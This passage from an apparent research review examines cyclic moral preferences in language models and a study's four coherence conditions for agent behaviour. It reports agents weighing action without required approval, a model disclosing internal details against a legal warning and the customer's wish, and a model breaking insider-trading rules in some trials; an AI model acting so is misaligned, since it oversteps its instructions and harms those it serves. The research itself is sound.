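| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 5% | 30% | 84% |
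| 20% | 67% | 96% |

In Wasson's experiment, 1.9% of triads were cyclic. An error rate of about 2% would be enough to produce that many without any true cycles. But several models showed the same cycle, which independent errors would be unlikely to produce.

Repeating each question reduces random error. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, taking the majority of five answers lowers the error rate to 0.9% and raises the chance that an observed cycle is genuine from 8% to 54%. With 11 answers per question, that chance rises to 97%.

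Asking repeatedly doesn't reduce systematic error. If a model gets the same 10% of pairs wrong every time, the chance stays at 8%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that presentation biases had confounded earlier results. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' answers. Varying the order and the labels can cancel biases like these, but it can't correct a false belief or a tendency to neglect duration.

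The starting probability of a true cycle should be higher for spectrum cases than for random triads. Hanson bases his claim that intuitions are mostly transitive on random options, such as charities, foods and films, and cites no study for it. Philosophers chose spectrum cases because they had a specific reason to think that near and distant comparisons might depend on different considerations. Someone who gives a spectrum a 20% chance of being truly cyclic should raise that to 67% after observing a cycle, even if each answer is wrong 10% of the time.

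But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and in spectrum cases they probably aren't. By Temkin's estimate, over 95% of people share each of the two judgements behind the cycle, so random error can't explain it, but a shared bias could. If people were so insensitive to long durations that 90% would report the cycle whether or not it was real, their reports would be no evidence either way, and the probability would stay at 20%. A model's answers may add even less than people's, since it could have learned them from human writing.

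Hanson may therefore be right about spectrum cases, but his appeal to noise isn't enough to show it. He would need evidence of a bias, such as a model making the same mistakes about water pumps.

### Several outlooks in one model

A model may also produce cycles because it serves people who disagree. Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call this "the problem of pluralism" in a 2026 *Nature* paper. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, they note that morality varies across domains and cultures, and suggest a global initiative to develop culturally specific tests. Wasson and colleagues summarize the paper as saying that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once instead of a single consistent one.

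Suppose a model adapts to users from three equally large communities, which rank three wrongs in the same three ways as the annotators in Condorcet's paradox. Every user gets transitive answers, but an evaluator who looked only at the pooled answers would find a majority cycle.

Wasson's team propose the mixture of orderings as a test of this kind of pluralism, and the high certainty model for high-stakes work that follows a fixed protocol. The first proposal is less convincing because their prompt contains no information about the user. A model that switched rankings could not choose the one that suits the user, so someone from one of the three communities would get another community's ranking two-thirds of the time.

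*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a more useful distinction by Sorensen and colleagues between three kinds of pluralism. A model with "Overton" pluralism sets out the range of reasonable answers, a "steerable" model adopts whichever outlook it is asked to, and a "distributional" model gives each answer as often as some population does. Only distributional pluralism would produce a cycle in forced choices from a single fixed prompt.

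An evaluator can check whether pluralism explains a cycle by specifying one outlook and asking all three questions within it. If the cycle remains, the model isn't applying that outlook consistently. This check requires a steerable model, and Snoswell and colleagues found that only 13 of the 69 papers they surveyed tested steerability. Even without the check, pluralism can't explain a cycle in which the model makes each choice 90% of the time, because no mixture of transitive rankings can produce such a cycle.

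### Four conditions for a coherent policy

Libert and colleagues try to avoid choosing between moral outlooks by testing only whether a model's behaviour is coherent. By a coherent policy, they mean one that responds to morally relevant changes in a situation and ignores irrelevant ones. They set four conditions:

- **Verdict stability.** Paraphrasing the situation doesn't change how often the model takes an action.
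- **Monotonicity.** As one morally relevant quantity increases, that rate may stay level or move in one direction, but it doesn't reverse.
- **Decisiveness.** The rate is close to 0% or 100%, not 50%.
- **Pareto viability.** The model doesn't choose an option if everyone affected prefers another and every relevant authority permits it.

Nine models acted as AI agents in three scenarios. In the first, the agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without the approval its instructions required. In the second, it had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could either answer a question about a financial company's data policy or just link to the policy. Each scenario had five paraphrases, five levels of stakes, and versions in which one option was clearly right. Each model went through 10,500 trials. Its score for a scenario was the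 geometric mean of its scores on the four conditions, so a zero on any condition gave a zero for the scenario.

No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. At one level of stakes, paraphrasing alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a spread above 50 points in at least one case. Success in one scenario didn't carry over to others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak but 0.21 on the data policy.

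The models generally did well on monotonicity, scoring below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Their decisiveness was often poor. On the data policy, six models scored below 0.20, so their choices were close to random. Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, and Libert and colleagues present the scores as a demonstration of the method. The effects of paraphrasing are still large enough to be worrying.

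The study didn't measure cycles, but Libert and colleagues write that cyclical preferences "unambiguously indicate an incoherent policy". Their own four conditions don't support this, because Fred could meet all of them and still have cyclic preferences. He could make the same choice however the menu was worded, never waver, switch to the cheaper dish once the price gap was large enough, and never pick a dish that was both worse and more expensive.

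Libert and colleagues also restrict monotonicity to one dimension at a time, because how much one consideration should count against another is morally contested. Cycles among options that differ in several ways depend on these same trade-offs, so they should be treated with the same caution.

They offer two explanations for the instability they found. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording obscures, or it may have no policy beyond its unstable responses. The difference matters to anyone who wants to dismiss a model's cycle as a slip, because a judgement can be a slip only if the model has a settled view to depart from. The judgement can be false under either explanation.

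### Passing by ignoring what matters

Fred could get rid of his cycle by ignoring price. He would then rank saltimbocca first, spaghetti second and pizza third, and would choose a $600 saltimbocca over a $2 pizza. Ignoring taste would also remove the cycle. Either way, he would do better on a cycle count than he does when he considers both price and taste.

Training a model to avoid cycles could cause the same problem. Reversing any one of the three answers in a cyclic triad removes the cycle, so a reward for fewer cycles doesn't favour the right correction. For example, a model that compared pains only by intensity would never produce a cycle, but it would judge one second of torture worse than decades of slightly milder torture.

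Models sometimes miss considerations that matter. In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at finding those features, although none had done worse on the standard scenarios of the first experiment. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most transitivity tests wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they use short descriptions that contain little besides the relevant features.

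In the chemical leak scenario, a model can get a high coherence score without responding to the stakes. Several smaller models did what the engineer on site asked at every level of harm, from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. This satisfies monotonicity, which allows the intervention rate to stay constant as the stakes rise. The behavior may also be sensible, since even a contained breach could justify stopping the leak. An evaluator could tell whether these models were considering the harm only by lowering the stakes until intervening made no sense.

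A firm preference can also make a model inflexible. On the data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive in favour of answering the customer's question. It kept giving details even after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to raise the coherence score could encourage this kind of rigid rule-following, though they haven't tested this. They recommend using the score to evaluate models and not as a reward in training, and the same advice makes sense for cycle counts.

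### What a report of cycles should state

Two models with the same cycle rate can have very different problems. A reader needs the following information to tell them apart:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact question, and whether the model could answer "equal" or "cannot compare" | A forced choice can create cycles among options that the model doesn't rank. |
| The model version, temperature and reasoning setting | When Libert's team ran an insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of trials at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. |
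| Any role or moral outlook in the prompt | Pooling answers given under different outlooks can create a cycle. |
| How the evaluator chose the options, and which features differ | Close calls produce more cycles, and a cycle on a single dimension is harder to defend. |
| Results for each order, wording and answer format, before any averaging | Averaging can create a ranking or destroy one. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues on models that gave opposite answers to identical questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. |
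| The number of answers per pair, an estimated error rate, and results on a factual control | These help a reader judge whether a cycle is likely to be an error. |
| Which triads are cyclic, and how often the model made each choice | A recurring cycle of strong choices is harder to attribute to noise or to switching between rankings. |
| How the answers change when one feature changes alone | This can reveal a model that avoids cycles by ignoring something important. |

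For example, a useful report of GPT-5.2's result in Wasson's experiment would include the three wrongs in its only cycle and the fact that the cycle appeared in both orders. It would also include the test's conditions: a single wording, reasoning off and no way to call two wrongs equally bad. Reporting only that 99.5% of the model's triads were transitive would be accurate but unhelpful.
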